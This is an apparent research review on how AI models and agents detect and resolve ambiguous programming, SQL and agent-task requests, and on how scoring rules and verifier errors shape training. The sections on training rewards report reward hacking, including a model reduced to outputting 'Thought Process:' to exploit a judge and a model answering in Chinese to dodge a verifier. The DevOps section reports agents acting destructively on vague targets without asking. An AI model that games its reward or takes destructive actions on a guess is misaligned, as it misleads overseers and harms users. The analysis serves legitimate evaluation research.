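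The fall in scores doesn't show whether the models recognised a second reading, since a model could guess the original reading every time without considering any other. A more informative measure is the conflict rate, the share of pairs among a model's five programs that differ on whether they pass at least one test. On HumanEval+, making the request ambiguous raised this rate from 5.7% to 22.1% for Qwen2.5-Coder, from 14.1% to 28.3% for GPT-4 and from 16.8% to 21.2% for Claude 3.5.

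Disagreement is therefore only a weak sign of ambiguity. Most pairs of programs didn't conflict on ambiguous requests, and some conflicted on clear ones, probably because of a bug. The measure misses some disagreements, because two programs can fail the same test with different outputs.

### When every sample follows one reading

One problem in MBPP, a collection of short Python problems for beginners, is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. The problem statement doesn't define "maximum" for such a list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number of any kind in every attempt, but the tests require the largest whole number. Because the attempts all agreed, a method that detects ambiguity by looking for disagreement between them would miss this one.

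Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, use the term "semantic collapse" for cases where a request has several readings but repeated sampling from a model gives only one group of equivalent programs. They treat two programs as equivalent if they return the same output on every test input. The collapse is benign if the group follows the intended reading and detrimental if it doesn't, but the samples alone can't show which has happened.

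They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on requests that earlier researchers had altered:

- MBPP+ has 378 problems, each in an ambiguous version, an incomplete version with a requirement removed, and a contradictory version with requirements that conflict.
- HumanEval+ has 164 problems, each in an underspecified version.
- LiveCodeBench contributed 182 recent competition problems, also in underspecified versions.

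The original problem always defines the intended reading. Richter and Papadakis count a collapse as detrimental if all the sampled programs behave alike and none passes the original tests. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1-mini with ten programs per request, as percentages of tasks.

| Altered benchmark | All ten agree | All ten agree and fail | All ten agree and fail, original wording |
|---|---|---|---|
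| MBPP+, ambiguous | 50.3 | 23.0 | 11.1 |
| MBPP+, incomplete | 56.1 | 32.3 | 11.1 |
| MBPP+, contradictory | 57.1 | 49.7 | 11.1 |
| HumanEval+, underspecified | 76.2 | 11.0 | 3.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 53.3 | 31.9 | 32.4 |

A detector that relies on disagreement would miss half of the ambiguous MBPP+ requests with this model, 59.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 73.0% with Qwen3. This is strong evidence against treating agreement as a sign that a request is clear.

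The detrimental figures are harder to interpret because they also count errors, such as ten programs that make the same mistake. On LiveCodeBench, the rate was about the same with the original wording, so difficulty probably explains most of those failures. On MBPP+, the increase over the original wording better reflects the effect of the altered requests. It was about 12 points for the ambiguous versions and 39 for the contradictory ones. "Detrimental" also means only that the programs don't match the original author's reading, so someone else who typed the same ambiguous words might have been satisfied with them.

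HumanEval+ has the opposite problem. Its requests include example inputs and outputs, which can settle the intended reading even after someone has made the prose vaguer, so agreement on one reading may be correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 92.8% of these tasks within ten attempts.

### Drawing more samples

More samples make it likelier that a less common reading will appear. Richter and Papadakis calculate how many are needed:

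```
k = ⌈ log δ / log(1 − ε) ⌉
```

If ten programs from a model all agree, the chance that another would behave differently is at most about 26%, with 95% confidence. With 25 programs, the limit falls to about 11%. A model that follows a second reading one time in five could therefore go undetected in a sample of ten.

Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 programs per request. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost over $391 for the 378 MBPP+ tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $13 for ten programs per task. They note that researchers have been generating fewer programs as models have become more expensive, from 25 in the ClarifyGPT study to ten or five in later work.

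Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's output is, costs nothing extra but helps only a little. At a temperature of 1.0, GPT-4.1-mini consistently failed on 10.3% of the original MBPP+ tasks, compared with 15.1% at 0.2.

Richter and Papadakis also simulated the whole ClarifyGPT procedure, with the user played by a language model that knew the intended program. GPT-4.1-mini's success rate on ambiguous MBPP+ requests rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, still below the 75.8% it achieved on the original problems. Part of the remaining gap comes from requests on which the sampled programs agreed, so the system asked nothing. When it did ask, its questions could only be about differences between the programs. If every program shares a misreading but they handle empty lists differently, the system will ask about empty lists and miss the misreading.

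### The same test with SQL

Saparina and Lapata found much the same with database questions when they compared IntentRL with parallel sampling, in which a model answers the same question several times independently. With a prompt that didn't mention ambiguity, ten answers from Qwen3 4B never covered every reading of an ambiguous AMBROSIA question. One answer covered 21.2% of the readings on average, five covered 24.2%, and ten covered no more than five did.

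On clear questions, however, ten answers raised recall from 56.3% to 66.7%. The model's answers therefore varied enough to correct some faulty queries but rarely reflected another reading of the question.

Sampling worked somewhat better on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. Ten sampled answers covered every reading for 18.7% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 10.6% for a single answer. When told to list the possible answers in one response, the same model covered every reading for 35.8%. The model could evidently produce some readings that it seldom gave unless prompted for them.

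On AMBROSIA, telling Qwen3 4B to list its answers raised full coverage to only 2.3%. This small model often writes faulty SQL, so the low score could reflect weak SQL as much as missed readings. GPT-5.4, which had similar instructions, is a better test. Its full coverage rose from 8.4% at low reasoning effort to only 16.0% at high effort.

GPT-5.4 must have missed or left out many readings even when told to look for them, because errors in writing SQL can't explain most of its failures. With high effort, it returned the right query for 82.2% of the clear questions, which are explicit versions of the ambiguous ones. If it had found every reading and written each query with that success rate, it would have covered all the readings for roughly 64% of the ambiguous questions.

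Models are unlikely to be inherently unable to recognise a second reading, though, since both IntentRL's training and AIR's instruction to find a different reading led models to produce more readings on the same benchmark.

### Asking a model whether a request is ambiguous

A more direct test is to show a model a request and ask whether it is ambiguous. Yang and colleagues did this with the original and altered Orchid requests. The models had to explain any ambiguity they found and didn't write code. GPT-4 then graded each response on four levels:

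- Unaware: the model finds no ambiguity.
- Detection: it calls the request ambiguous but doesn't identify the cause.
- Localisation: it identifies the ambiguous words.
- Tackling: it gives plausible readings or suggests a way to clarify them.

People who checked 50 of these grades agreed with 96%.

The models flagged most ambiguous requests, but only about half of the requests they flagged were ambiguous. With equal numbers of clear and ambiguous requests, flagging at random would also give a precision of 50%. Assuming that Yang and colleagues compared each altered request with its original, the published scores imply the following false-alarm rates for lexical ambiguity.

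| Model and source of tasks | Ambiguous requests flagged (%) | Precision (%) | Implied share of clear requests flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5, HumanEval+ | 97.0 | 50.8 | 94 |
| GPT-4, HumanEval+ | 78.7 | 55.2 | 64 |
| GPT-4, BigCodeBench | 79.3 | 47.4 | 88 |

On the BigCodeBench tasks, GPT-4 flagged clear requests as ambiguous more often than it flagged ambiguous ones. Claude 3.5 flagged nearly every request, so its score of 97.0% is almost no evidence that it recognised ambiguity.

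Some of the false alarms may be correct, because Yang and colleagues treated the original requests as clear, but audits of other benchmarks have found ambiguity in theirs. Asking a model whether a request is ambiguous also encourages it to say yes. The models tested are all old, so newer ones might do better.

A model's explanations are better evidence that it recognises a second reading than its yes-or-no answers. For lexical ambiguity in HumanEval+ tasks, Claude 3.5 gave plausible readings or a way to clarify them for 59.8% of the altered requests. On BigCodeBench it did so for 22.0%. For another 70.1%, it called the request ambiguous without finding the cause.

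### Finding the columns behind the ambiguity

In *CLARITY*, Sarwar, Moghimifar and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in text-to-SQL. Their method takes a clear question from Spider or BIRD and replaces a column name or stored value with a word that fits several. One question asks for the "date claim" of every claim whose "amount" is no higher than the average, but the database has separate dates for making and settling a claim, and separate amounts claimed and settled. GPT-5 wrote the questions and three other models checked them. When people reviewed a sample of 448, most categories scored above 90%, though only 81.2% of BIRD's ambiguous-value questions fitted the definition.

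AmbiSQL, an existing ambiguity detector, was tested with two measures. Detection accuracy is the share of questions in which it found any ambiguity. Match accuracy is the share in which it also identified the schema elements responsible.

| Questions | Detection accuracy (%) | Match accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spider, one ambiguous column | 99.6 | 57.8 |
| Spider, two ambiguous columns | 100.0 | 20.4 |
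| BIRD, one ambiguous column | 98.9 | 50.1 |
| BIRD, two ambiguous columns | 100.0 | 5.4 |

These questions are all ambiguous, so a detector that flagged every question would also score 100% on detection. Match accuracy matters more to a user, because a system that detects only that a question is ambiguous might ask about the wrong word and then guess between the two dates.

Match accuracy may be somewhat too strict. Some mismatches came from confusing words that look alike with words that have similar meanings, a distinction between types of ambiguity that a user wouldn't care about. The results for two columns also come from small sets, about 96 questions from Spider and 45 from BIRD.

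A separate experiment with GPT-5 supports the idea that finding the relevant columns is the difficult part. The model had to list every valid query for questions with two ambiguous columns. It returned exactly the right set for 23.4% of questions when the prompt contained ordinary worked examples, and for 60.1% when those examples also marked the ambiguous words and the columns each could refer to. The test questions were unmarked, so GPT-5 had to work out these links itself. The share of questions for which it returned at least one valid query rose much less, from 61.4% to 70.1%, so the marks helped mainly with finding the remaining readings.

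### How often agents ask

Agents that carry out longer tasks can stop and ask a question at any point. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often they do so when part of a task is unclear. It adapts 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions and writing a sales report. Each task has a complete version and six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. For example, a request for an exact line count becomes a request for "a suitable summary" when the goal is ambiguous. When the goal is missing, the request includes the name of the input file but not what to produce.

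The researchers ran five models in each of four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context. Three attempts at every version made 20,160 runs. GPT-5.5 labelled the agents' explicit requests to the user for information or permission, and the researchers checked its labels. Nobody answered these requests. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the intended task and met all its constraints, including any the agent hadn't been told about.

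| What was unclear | Success (%) | Runs in which the agent asked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.0 | 13.2 |
| Goal, missing | 12.5 | 31.8 |
| Context, ambiguous | 27.8 | 11.7 |
| Context, missing | 19.4 | 15.6 |
| Constraints, ambiguous | 33.7 | 5.8 |
| Constraints, missing | 0.0 | 4.9 |

Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with the complete version. When information was ambiguous or missing, they asked for clarification in only about 14% of runs on average. They asked more often when the goal was missing than when it had several readings, presumably because the omission is hard to overlook.

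The low rate for missing constraints is weak evidence of whether models can recognise a second reading, because the wording of a request that doesn't mention that some files are off limits may give the agent no reason to suspect a restriction. The ambiguous versions are closer to requests with two readings, and agents asked in at most 13.2% of those runs.

Huang and colleagues estimated how much asking the user could help by replacing the result of each run in which the agent asked with the same system's average on the complete version of the task. Success with a missing goal rose from 12.5% to 36.6%. But agents had asked in only 37.0% of the cases where full information could have turned failure into success, and in about 13% when the goal or context was ambiguous. The estimate also assumes that the user's reply would supply all the missing information.

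### Not noticing and not asking

The harness had a large effect on how often the same model asked. Averaged over the six incomplete versions of the same tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs with a harness called NullClaw and in 3.0% with one called OpenClaw. The lower figure therefore doesn't measure how often the model can recognise a gap.

Models asked more often on average with NullClaw than with the other harnesses, by 17.0 percentage points on incomplete tasks and 6.3 on complete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol was an exception, asking in 10.5% of runs with NullClaw and 19.4% with OpenClaw. Because the average gap was larger on incomplete tasks, the extra requests were at least partly a response to missing information. A harness can also change what the model sees, so some of the difference could still come from models noticing more.

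An agent that doesn't ask for missing information hasn't necessarily guessed it. Huang and colleagues examined 141 runs of GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness with the goal missing. In 112 of them, the agent broke no rules but didn't finish the task. It asked for information in 55 of these runs but not in the other 57. In some of those 57 runs, the agent may have noticed that the goal was missing, while in others it may have run out of time or made a mistake.

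PlanPool's experiments provide clearer evidence that a model can notice a second reading without asking about it, since Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes wrote down a question for the user and then never asked it. GPT-5.4's results on AMBROSIA suggest that models also fail to notice readings, because it usually returned an incomplete set even though it was told to list every reading and had no reason to hold one back. Counting clarifying questions can't show which failure is more common.

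Semantic collapse, where sampled programs all follow the same reading, doesn't show that a model can't recognise a second one. A model might assign one reading a probability of 95% and another 5%. If it always writes a program for the likelier reading, ten samples will agree even though the model could describe the alternative when asked. Training can strengthen this tendency if it rewards only the reference reading. Disagreement between samples is therefore an unreliable test for ambiguity.

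Researchers could separate the two failures by testing the same model on the same requests in three ways:

1. Give it the request with no mention of ambiguity, and record whether it asks, states an assumption or offers alternatives.
2. In a new conversation, ask it to describe any other reading that would change the result.
3. Give it the second reading and ask for the matching program or query.

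If a model commits to one reading in step 1 but describes a valid second reading in step 2, it can find the second reading but doesn't raise it unprompted. If it fails step 2 but passes step 3, it can write the program for the second reading but didn't find that reading itself. A failure in step 3 points to a lack of programming skill. Passing step 2 wouldn't prove that the model had thought of the second reading during step 1, because the question itself prompts it to look for one. But step 2 would show whether an instruction to look for other readings is likely to help.

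### Measuring false alarms on ordinary requests

Most of the ambiguous requests in these experiments are artificial. Researchers or models removed a detail, swapped in a vaguer word or built a database around two readings. These changes may leave clues, such as an oddly general word in an otherwise precise question, or they may be harder to spot than the gaps people leave naturally, so the results may not apply to real users' requests.

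A detector's usefulness also depends on how many requests are ambiguous. If 160 of 1,000 ordinary requests were ambiguous, which is close to the upper limit from the larger BIRD audit, a detector with GPT-4's rates on the HumanEval+ tasks would correctly flag about 126 of them. It would also flag about 537 of the 840 clear requests, so four out of five of its questions would interrupt someone whose request was clear. When half of the requests are ambiguous, 55% of the same detector's flags are correct, so a balanced test makes it look much more useful than it would be on ordinary requests.

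The study proposed in the previous section would supply both the real requests for a convincing test and the readings to look for. Researchers could then report four figures for each model:

- the share of ambiguous requests that it flags
- the share of clear requests that it flags
- the share of ambiguous requests for which it describes a reading that the annotators accepted
- the share of ambiguous requests on which it asks or offers alternatives without being told to

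The first two figures have to appear together, because a model can reach 100% on the first by flagging everything. The third would show whether a model flags a request as ambiguous without identifying its different readings. A large gap between the third and fourth would mean that the model finds readings it doesn't mention, which instructions or a different harness might fix. If the third figure were also low, the model would first have to get better at finding readings.

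## What each scoring rule rewards, compared with what serves the user

A system that has found both readings of the $150 request must still pick one, list both or ask the user which was meant. The scoring rule determines which choice gets the most marks, but the best choice for the user depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how much trouble a question causes.

### One request under every rule

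Suppose that 60% of people who send the $150 request want the price applied to both kinds of business, and 40% want it applied only to the wellness programs. Suppose also that the benchmark's author is a random member of this group, and that the system writes correct SQL for either reading.

With one reference answer, a system that always picks the likelier reading scores 0.60 on average. A system that picks each reading as often as people mean it does worse:

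```
0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52
```

The rule therefore favours always answering with the more likely reading. The table gives average scores for other outputs and rules. In the last column, a simulated user answers questions with the author's reading, and asking a question carries no penalty. Nobody replies under the other rules, so a question scores 0. A dash means the verifier accepts only one query.

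| Output | One reference | Any valid reading | Recall | Precision | One reference, with replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelier reading every time | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Less likely reading every time | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Random choice, 60/40 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Both readings | – | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Both readings and a wrong query | – | – | 1.00 | 0.67 | – |
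| A question, then a query | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

### Raising the score without helping the user

When a test has a single reference answer, a system scores higher by guessing the annotators' habits. If the annotators applied the price only to the wellness programs 70% of the time, a system that always chose that reading would score 0.70 but give only 40% of users what they wanted. ROSE's re-scoring of BIRD suggests that some systems trained for SQL have already learned such habits. A wrong answer and no answer both score 0, so guessing never scores lower than admitting doubt.

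Accepting any valid reading does not reward a system for choosing the likelier one, as the top-seller example showed, and can favour the less likely one. Suppose 60% of users mean the likelier reading and 40% mean the other. A model writes correct SQL 80% of the time for the likelier reading and 95% of the time for the less likely one, which needs one fewer condition. The model would score highest by always choosing the less likely reading, but this would satisfy 38% of users (0.4 × 0.95), while always choosing the likelier one would satisfy 48% (0.6 × 0.8).

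Scoring on recall rewards a system for listing extra queries. Suppose a system is sure of one query and thinks a second has probability q of matching another valid reading of the request. If the second doesn't match, the request has only one valid reading. Adding the second query never lowers recall, so a system scored on recall should add it however small q is. A system scored on precision should leave it out, because adding it never raises precision.

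F1 favours adding the second query when q is above 0.5. A valid second query raises the score from 0.67 to 1 on an ambiguous request, while an incorrect one lowers it from 1 to 0.67 on a clear request. IntentRL's switch between recall and precision rewards gives the same threshold. None of these thresholds accounts for how long the user needs to read the list or what happens if they never see the second reading.

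If replies are available and the rule doesn't penalize questions, a system that is 99% sure what the request means still raises its expected score by 0.01 by asking. The rule therefore encourages needless questions. A limit on questions reduces their number, but an unnecessary question within the limit still carries no penalty unless it uses up a turn the system needed.

### What answers and questions are worth to the user

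The same choices look different when the score represents the user's interests. Let a right answer be worth 1, let a wrong answer cost L, and let a question cost c. If the system's best reading has probability p of being the intended one, the two choices are worth, on average:

```
commit:  p − (1 − p)L
ask:     1 − c
```

This assumes that the reply settles the matter and that the system then writes the right query. Asking is better when

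```
c < (1 − p)(1 + L)
```

With L = 1, a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. For the $150 request, p is 0.6, so a question is worth asking if it takes away less than 0.8 of the value of a right answer. If p were 0.95, the limit would be 0.1.

In an office, c might be small. Suppose a right answer saves a manager ten minutes, a wrong one wastes ten, and a question takes half a minute. Then c is 0.05, and the system should ask unless it is at least 97.5% sure of its answer. But if the manager has gone to a meeting and returns an hour later to find a question instead of a table, c is much larger.

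Stating the assumption beside the answer makes committing to one interpretation less risky. If that lowered L from 1 to 0.2, the limit for the $150 request would fall from 0.8 to 0.48.

Replies don't always settle the matter. If the system gives the right answer with probability a after asking, the condition becomes

```
c < (a − p)(1 + L)
```

With a = 0.9 and L = 1, the limit is 0.6 when p = 0.6. When p = 0.95, the limit is negative, so asking a question would make the result worse even if the question carried no penalty. This could happen if a system misunderstood the reply or wrote worse SQL after a long conversation.

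For a list, let r be the cost of reading it and e the probability that the user picks the wrong item. If the list includes the intended result, it is worth

```
list:  1 − r − e(1 + L)
```

If users never pick wrongly, a list beats a question whenever it takes less effort to read than the question takes to answer. It beats committing when the reading effort, r, is below (1 − p)(1 + L). Suppose reading each extra table lowers the list's value to the user by 0.05. IntentRL returns three distinct results on average, so the two extra tables would lower it by 0.10, which cancels the list's benefit when p is 0.95 and L is 1. If the user also picks the wrong table one time in ten, the list loses another 0.20. Descriptions that don't match their queries, like those for IntentRL's horror and thriller films, make this mistake more likely.

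The formulas also show the assumptions about users built into each benchmark. When a benchmark has a single reference answer and doesn't reply to questions, L is 0 because a wrong answer earns nothing, and c is 1 because asking a question gives up the whole value of the task. If questions are free, c is 0. If every valid reading is accepted, p is 1, as if every user wanted whichever reading the system chose. A benchmark could instead subtract L for a wrong answer and c for each question. Both values would need to be published, preferably with results for several alternatives, because a bank and a student would choose different values.

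### When a wrong guess changes data

A wrong total in a report can waste a few minutes, but a command that deletes the wrong records can do far more harm. With L = 20 and p = 0.95, the limit on c rises from 0.1 to 1.05, so the system should ask even if asking would cancel out the task's entire value. Execution accuracy scores both mistakes as 0.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents take more care when mistakes do more harm. They wrote 69 families of tasks in DevOps (releasing and running software), such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. Each family has 32 versions, which differ in how clearly the request states the action, how precisely it names the target, and how far the damage could spread. The agents ran in isolated containers without needing human approval, and a script checked what they changed.

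Across five combinations of model and harness, agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the possible damage was contained and in 64.0% when it could spread to shared or production systems. The clarity of the target affected the result much more. When the request named the target exactly, agents that acted did exactly what was intended in 67.9% of runs. When the request used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one", agents that acted did so in only 8.6% of runs. Agents still acted in 59.5% of runs with vague requests, compared with 70.9% of runs with exact ones.

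Agents asked in between 1.7% of runs (DeepSeek-v4) and 44.5% (Claude Haiku 4.5 in its maker's harness). These percentages don't predict accident rates, because Ji and colleagues turned off the confirmations that a company might require. They also counted only one action per task as safe, so some of the failures may be defensible choices. But the near-identical action rates are good evidence that these agents don't adjust for L as the formula recommends.

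### Errors in a training reward

The choice of rule matters even more in training, because it changes the model's later answers. In reinforcement learning of the kind behind IntentRL, a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) turns the rewards for a group of answers to the same request into an advantage for each answer:

```
advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation
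```

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied what happens when the verifier makes mistakes. They describe it with two rates. FP, the false-positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and FN, the false-negative rate, is the share of correct answers that it rejects. A correct answer then earns 1 − FN on average, and a wrong one earns FP. The difference is

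```
J = 1 − FP − FN
```

A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that accepts answers at random has a J of 0. If w is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, their analysis predicts that it changes during training at the rate

```
dw/dt = −η × (J / σ) × w²(1 − w)²
```

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, the share of wrong answers shrinks. If J is 0 it has no direction, and if J is negative it grows until the wrong answers take over. On this account, a positive J below 1 slows learning but doesn't change where it ends.

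Rad and colleagues checked this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, but the runs with noisy rewards never quite matched the run with clean ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

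The expert judgements used to test ROSE give a rough idea of J for text-to-SQL verifiers.

| Verifier | FN | FP | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution accuracy | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Prover alone | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Prover and Refuter | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

The sample probably makes execution accuracy look worse than it is, so execution accuracy should have a higher J in ordinary training. J also doesn't measure whether the errors follow a pattern, which matters a great deal.

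### Rejecting the same valid reading every time

Suppose a model writes ten correct queries for the $150 request. Six apply the price to both kinds of business, as the reference does, and four apply it only to the wellness programs. The verifier accepts the six and rejects the four, so the false-negative rate (FN) is 0.4. The group's average reward is 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.49. Each query that follows the reference gets an advantage of +0.82 and each of the others gets −1.22, so training discourages a valid reading of the request.

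A verifier that rejected 40% of correct queries at random would have the same FN and, if FP is also the same, the same J. But a query for either reading would have a 60% chance of a reward, so the errors wouldn't favour either reading. Both queries would still get a higher average reward than a wrong query if FP was below 0.6.

Gupta and Joshi call a verifier's error systematic if it depends on something about the answer other than whether it is correct. They conclude from the studies in their survey that the pattern of errors matters more than the rate. Random errors mostly slow training, but a model can adapt to systematic ones. In one experiment they cite, a verifier rejected answers in English, and the model avoided rejection by answering in Chinese. Similarly, a text-to-SQL model can avoid rejection by adopting the annotators' usual reading of an ambiguous request.

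Systematic rejection of correct answers is common in mathematics, often for reasons unrelated to meaning. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers in equivalent forms and ran 307,420 checks on them using four answer checkers. The checkers accepted 53.8% to 95.2% of the equivalent forms they were claimed to handle. One accepted an expression but rejected the same expression followed by a full stop. Xin didn't train any models on rewards from these checkers. In a training study that Gupta and Joshi cite, correcting a checker's natural false negatives raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46.

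When the verifier rejects a reading, the model has to change the meaning of its answer to earn the reward, whereas it can learn to add or omit a full stop without changing the meaning. If annotators choose one reading for 60% of similar requests and another for 40%, training favours the first, for the same reason that 0.60 beats 0.52 in the table. The model may then stop producing the second reading, in which case a detector that looks for disagreement between its answers will find none.

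Accepting any valid reading removes this pressure, but the model may still stop using one of the readings. Rad and colleagues predict that when several kinds of answer are correct, training settles on the one that was most likely at the start, so a model could end up always committing to the reading it favoured at first. They derived this from a simplified model of training, and nobody has shown that it happens with the readings of real requests.

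If a language model decides which readings are valid, the model being trained can also learn to exploit that judge's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the judge tended to approve answers that began with a standard reasoning phrase. By the end, 94.26% of the trained model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". ROSE's Prover would be a risky training reward on its own because of its high FP. Adding the Refuter reduces the risk, but a static test can't show whether a model in training would learn to exploit the remaining mistakes.

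### Training on faulty BIRD questions

The best direct evidence from text-to-SQL concerns faulty training data in general. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, took 600 random items from BIRD's training set and corrected the 372 that had faults. They trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters, once on the original items and once on the corrected ones. They tested both versions of each model on a selection of BIRD questions that another team had corrected.

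Models trained on the original items scored 5.7 to 12.1 percentage points lower than models trained on the corrected ones. Zhu and Kang also tried PGFC, a method that adjusts the training signal for the verifier's error rates. It assumes that errors don't depend on the question, but annotation errors do. Models trained on the original items with PGFC still scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on corrected data. The comparison is strong evidence that faulty items harm training, because the requests and databases were the same in the original and corrected data.

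Zhu and Choi found a similar effect with about 2,500 items, in which they corrected 52.1% of the reference queries, 26.2% of the questions and 18.2% of the notes. Qwen3-235B scored higher after training on these items than after training on the original BIRD data, by 11 points on a test set with corrected questions, notes and queries, and by 16 points on a version with only the queries corrected. The second version still contained the unclear questions, so training on clear questions didn't make the model worse at handling unclear ones in that test.

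They also found signs that models copy the annotators' mistakes. Many of BIRD's original queries omit the DISTINCT keyword where the question requires it, and a model trained on the uncorrected data used it correctly in only 5 of the 30 problems that needed it.

In the same paper, a model trained with ordinary result-based rewards failed 33 questions in a validation set. In eight of them, its query followed a plausible reading that the question's note was meant to rule out. One note defines "sodium-free" as a sodium value of 0, but the model counted recipes with less than 5.

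Zhu and Choi responded by rewarding the steps the model took as well as its result. The model had to turn each note into a condition and check the final query against it, and it lost marks for skipping either step. After this change, only one of the 23 remaining failures came from ignoring a note. The numbers are small, but they suggest that training can teach a model to use information about which reading is intended. They don't show that it can learn to notice a second reading when there is no note.

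None of these experiments isolates ambiguity as the cause of the lower scores. The faulty items include both unclear questions and plain mistakes, and the corrections changed questions, notes and queries together. A large part of the drop in scores could come from reference queries that are wrong under every interpretation of the question.

### Errors that don't change the result

A reward based on query results also misses some differences completely. Muraleedharan Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Blindness*, define how strongly a reward R responds to a type of error e:

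```
RES(R, e) = | average R with the error − average R without it |
```

If Reward Error Sensitivity (RES) is 0, queries with and without the error get the same average advantage. Training then has no signal directed at removing the error, according to the paper's theorem. The error can still become rarer by chance or because it tends to occur with other mistakes that do affect the reward.

A query that counts female students might also join an unnecessary table of courses. If the count stays the same, the query gets full marks for execution accuracy, even though it is slower and could break when the database changes.

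Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a simulation of GRPO in which 20% of queries initially had a faulty join. When these joins never changed the result, the share of queries with faulty joins was still 20% after 2,000 steps. Mistakes in filter conditions, which usually changed the result, fell from 30% to 0.4%. When 30% of the faulty joins changed the result, the faulty-join rate fell to 5.4% by step 500. Adding rewards from error detectors brought it down to 2.1%, or 3.3% if the detectors were unreliable.

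The simulation's results match the mathematical predictions, but it involved no language model. The paper's error rates for actual systems come from earlier tests of prompted models, so they don't show how training changes a text-to-SQL model.

The paper's definition of sensitivity can be applied to the choice of reading, though the paper doesn't study ambiguity. Suppose all queries are correct SQL and the "error" is choosing the less likely reading of the $150 request. If the reference follows each reading as often as users mean it, the likelier reading gets an average reward of 0.6 and the other gets 0.4, so the sensitivity is 0.2. If the verifier accepts any valid reading, both get 1 and the sensitivity is 0. A model trained on that second reward can learn to write valid queries but gets no direct signal about which reading users prefer.

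The sensitivity is also 0 under a single reference if both readings happen to return the same result, as in the earlier example of the pending order.

### Learning when a question is worth asking

Training could instead reward a question according to how much it improves the outcome. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing what happens when an agent asks with what happens when it carries on without asking. In the paper's example, an agent has to choose between two flights with the same airline but different arrival times. Asking for the latest acceptable arrival time would help the agent choose, while asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but wouldn't help with the choice.

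They define the residual query value of a question z at a point h in the conversation as

```
g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)
```

Q is the expected value if the agent asks z, and V is the expected value if it continues without being made to ask. Both include any penalty the benchmark places on interaction. The agent may still choose to ask a question after continuing, so g measures only what the extra question adds. Under the assumptions of the earlier formula, g equals (a − p)(1 + L) − c.

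Training works as follows:

1. From the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden goal, the agent completes the task several times after asking a chosen question and several times after carrying on.
2. The difference between the average outcomes gives an estimate of g.
3. A small model called the controller learns to predict this value from the conversation and the question.
4. The same outcomes train the agent to choose useful questions and act on the replies.
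5. The process repeats with the updated agent, because a question can become more or less valuable as the agent improves.

In use, the controller compares the predicted values of a fixed set of questions. It asks the question with the highest value if that value is above 0, and otherwise lets the agent continue.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and tested it in ten settings from four benchmarks, including travel planning, customer service and requests with missing information. CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten. On travel planning it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative. Some other leads were small, such as 24.9% against 24.2% in the telecom setting, which is well within the variation between training runs.

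Huang and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing which questions to try during training, one based on the value of the outcome and the other on how much information a question reveals. Choosing by outcome gave higher average scores in all six settings. In two of them, choosing by information gave lower scores than using no guidance. This supports judging questions by what they change, which is also the idea behind CONTRA's comparison of programs.

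The agent sometimes gave a correct final answer without fully clarifying the request. On one set of incomplete requests, CLEAT answered 48.4% correctly but settled every required point in only 34.9%. Tests of text-to-SQL show the same gap between correct answers and grounded success.

None of the ten settings involved writing SQL or general programs, and all the users were simulated. The method also needs to restart a conversation many times with the same hidden goal, which is easy in a simulation but hard with people. The controller can only learn the penalties in its training data. If a benchmark doesn't penalize questions, a positive predicted value doesn't mean the question would be worth a real user's time.

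### Experiments that could decide between the rules

One experiment could show how much harm ambiguity does in training. Researchers would take the BIRD items whose questions Zhu and Choi reworded because they had several readings, and correct the reference queries everywhere. They would then train copies of one model on four versions of these items, with equal compute:

- A: the clarified question, with one reference
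- B: the original question, with the same reference
- C: the original question, with every valid reading accepted
- D: the clarified question, with correct answers losing their reward at random as often as B rejects a valid reading

Comparing A with B would measure the effect of ambiguity without annotation mistakes. Comparing B with D would show whether rejecting the same reading every time does more harm than random rejection. Comparing B with C would show whether accepting any valid reading prevents that harm. The researchers would have to test each model on clear requests to see whether it writes worse SQL, and on ambiguous requests to see whether it has stopped producing the second reading.

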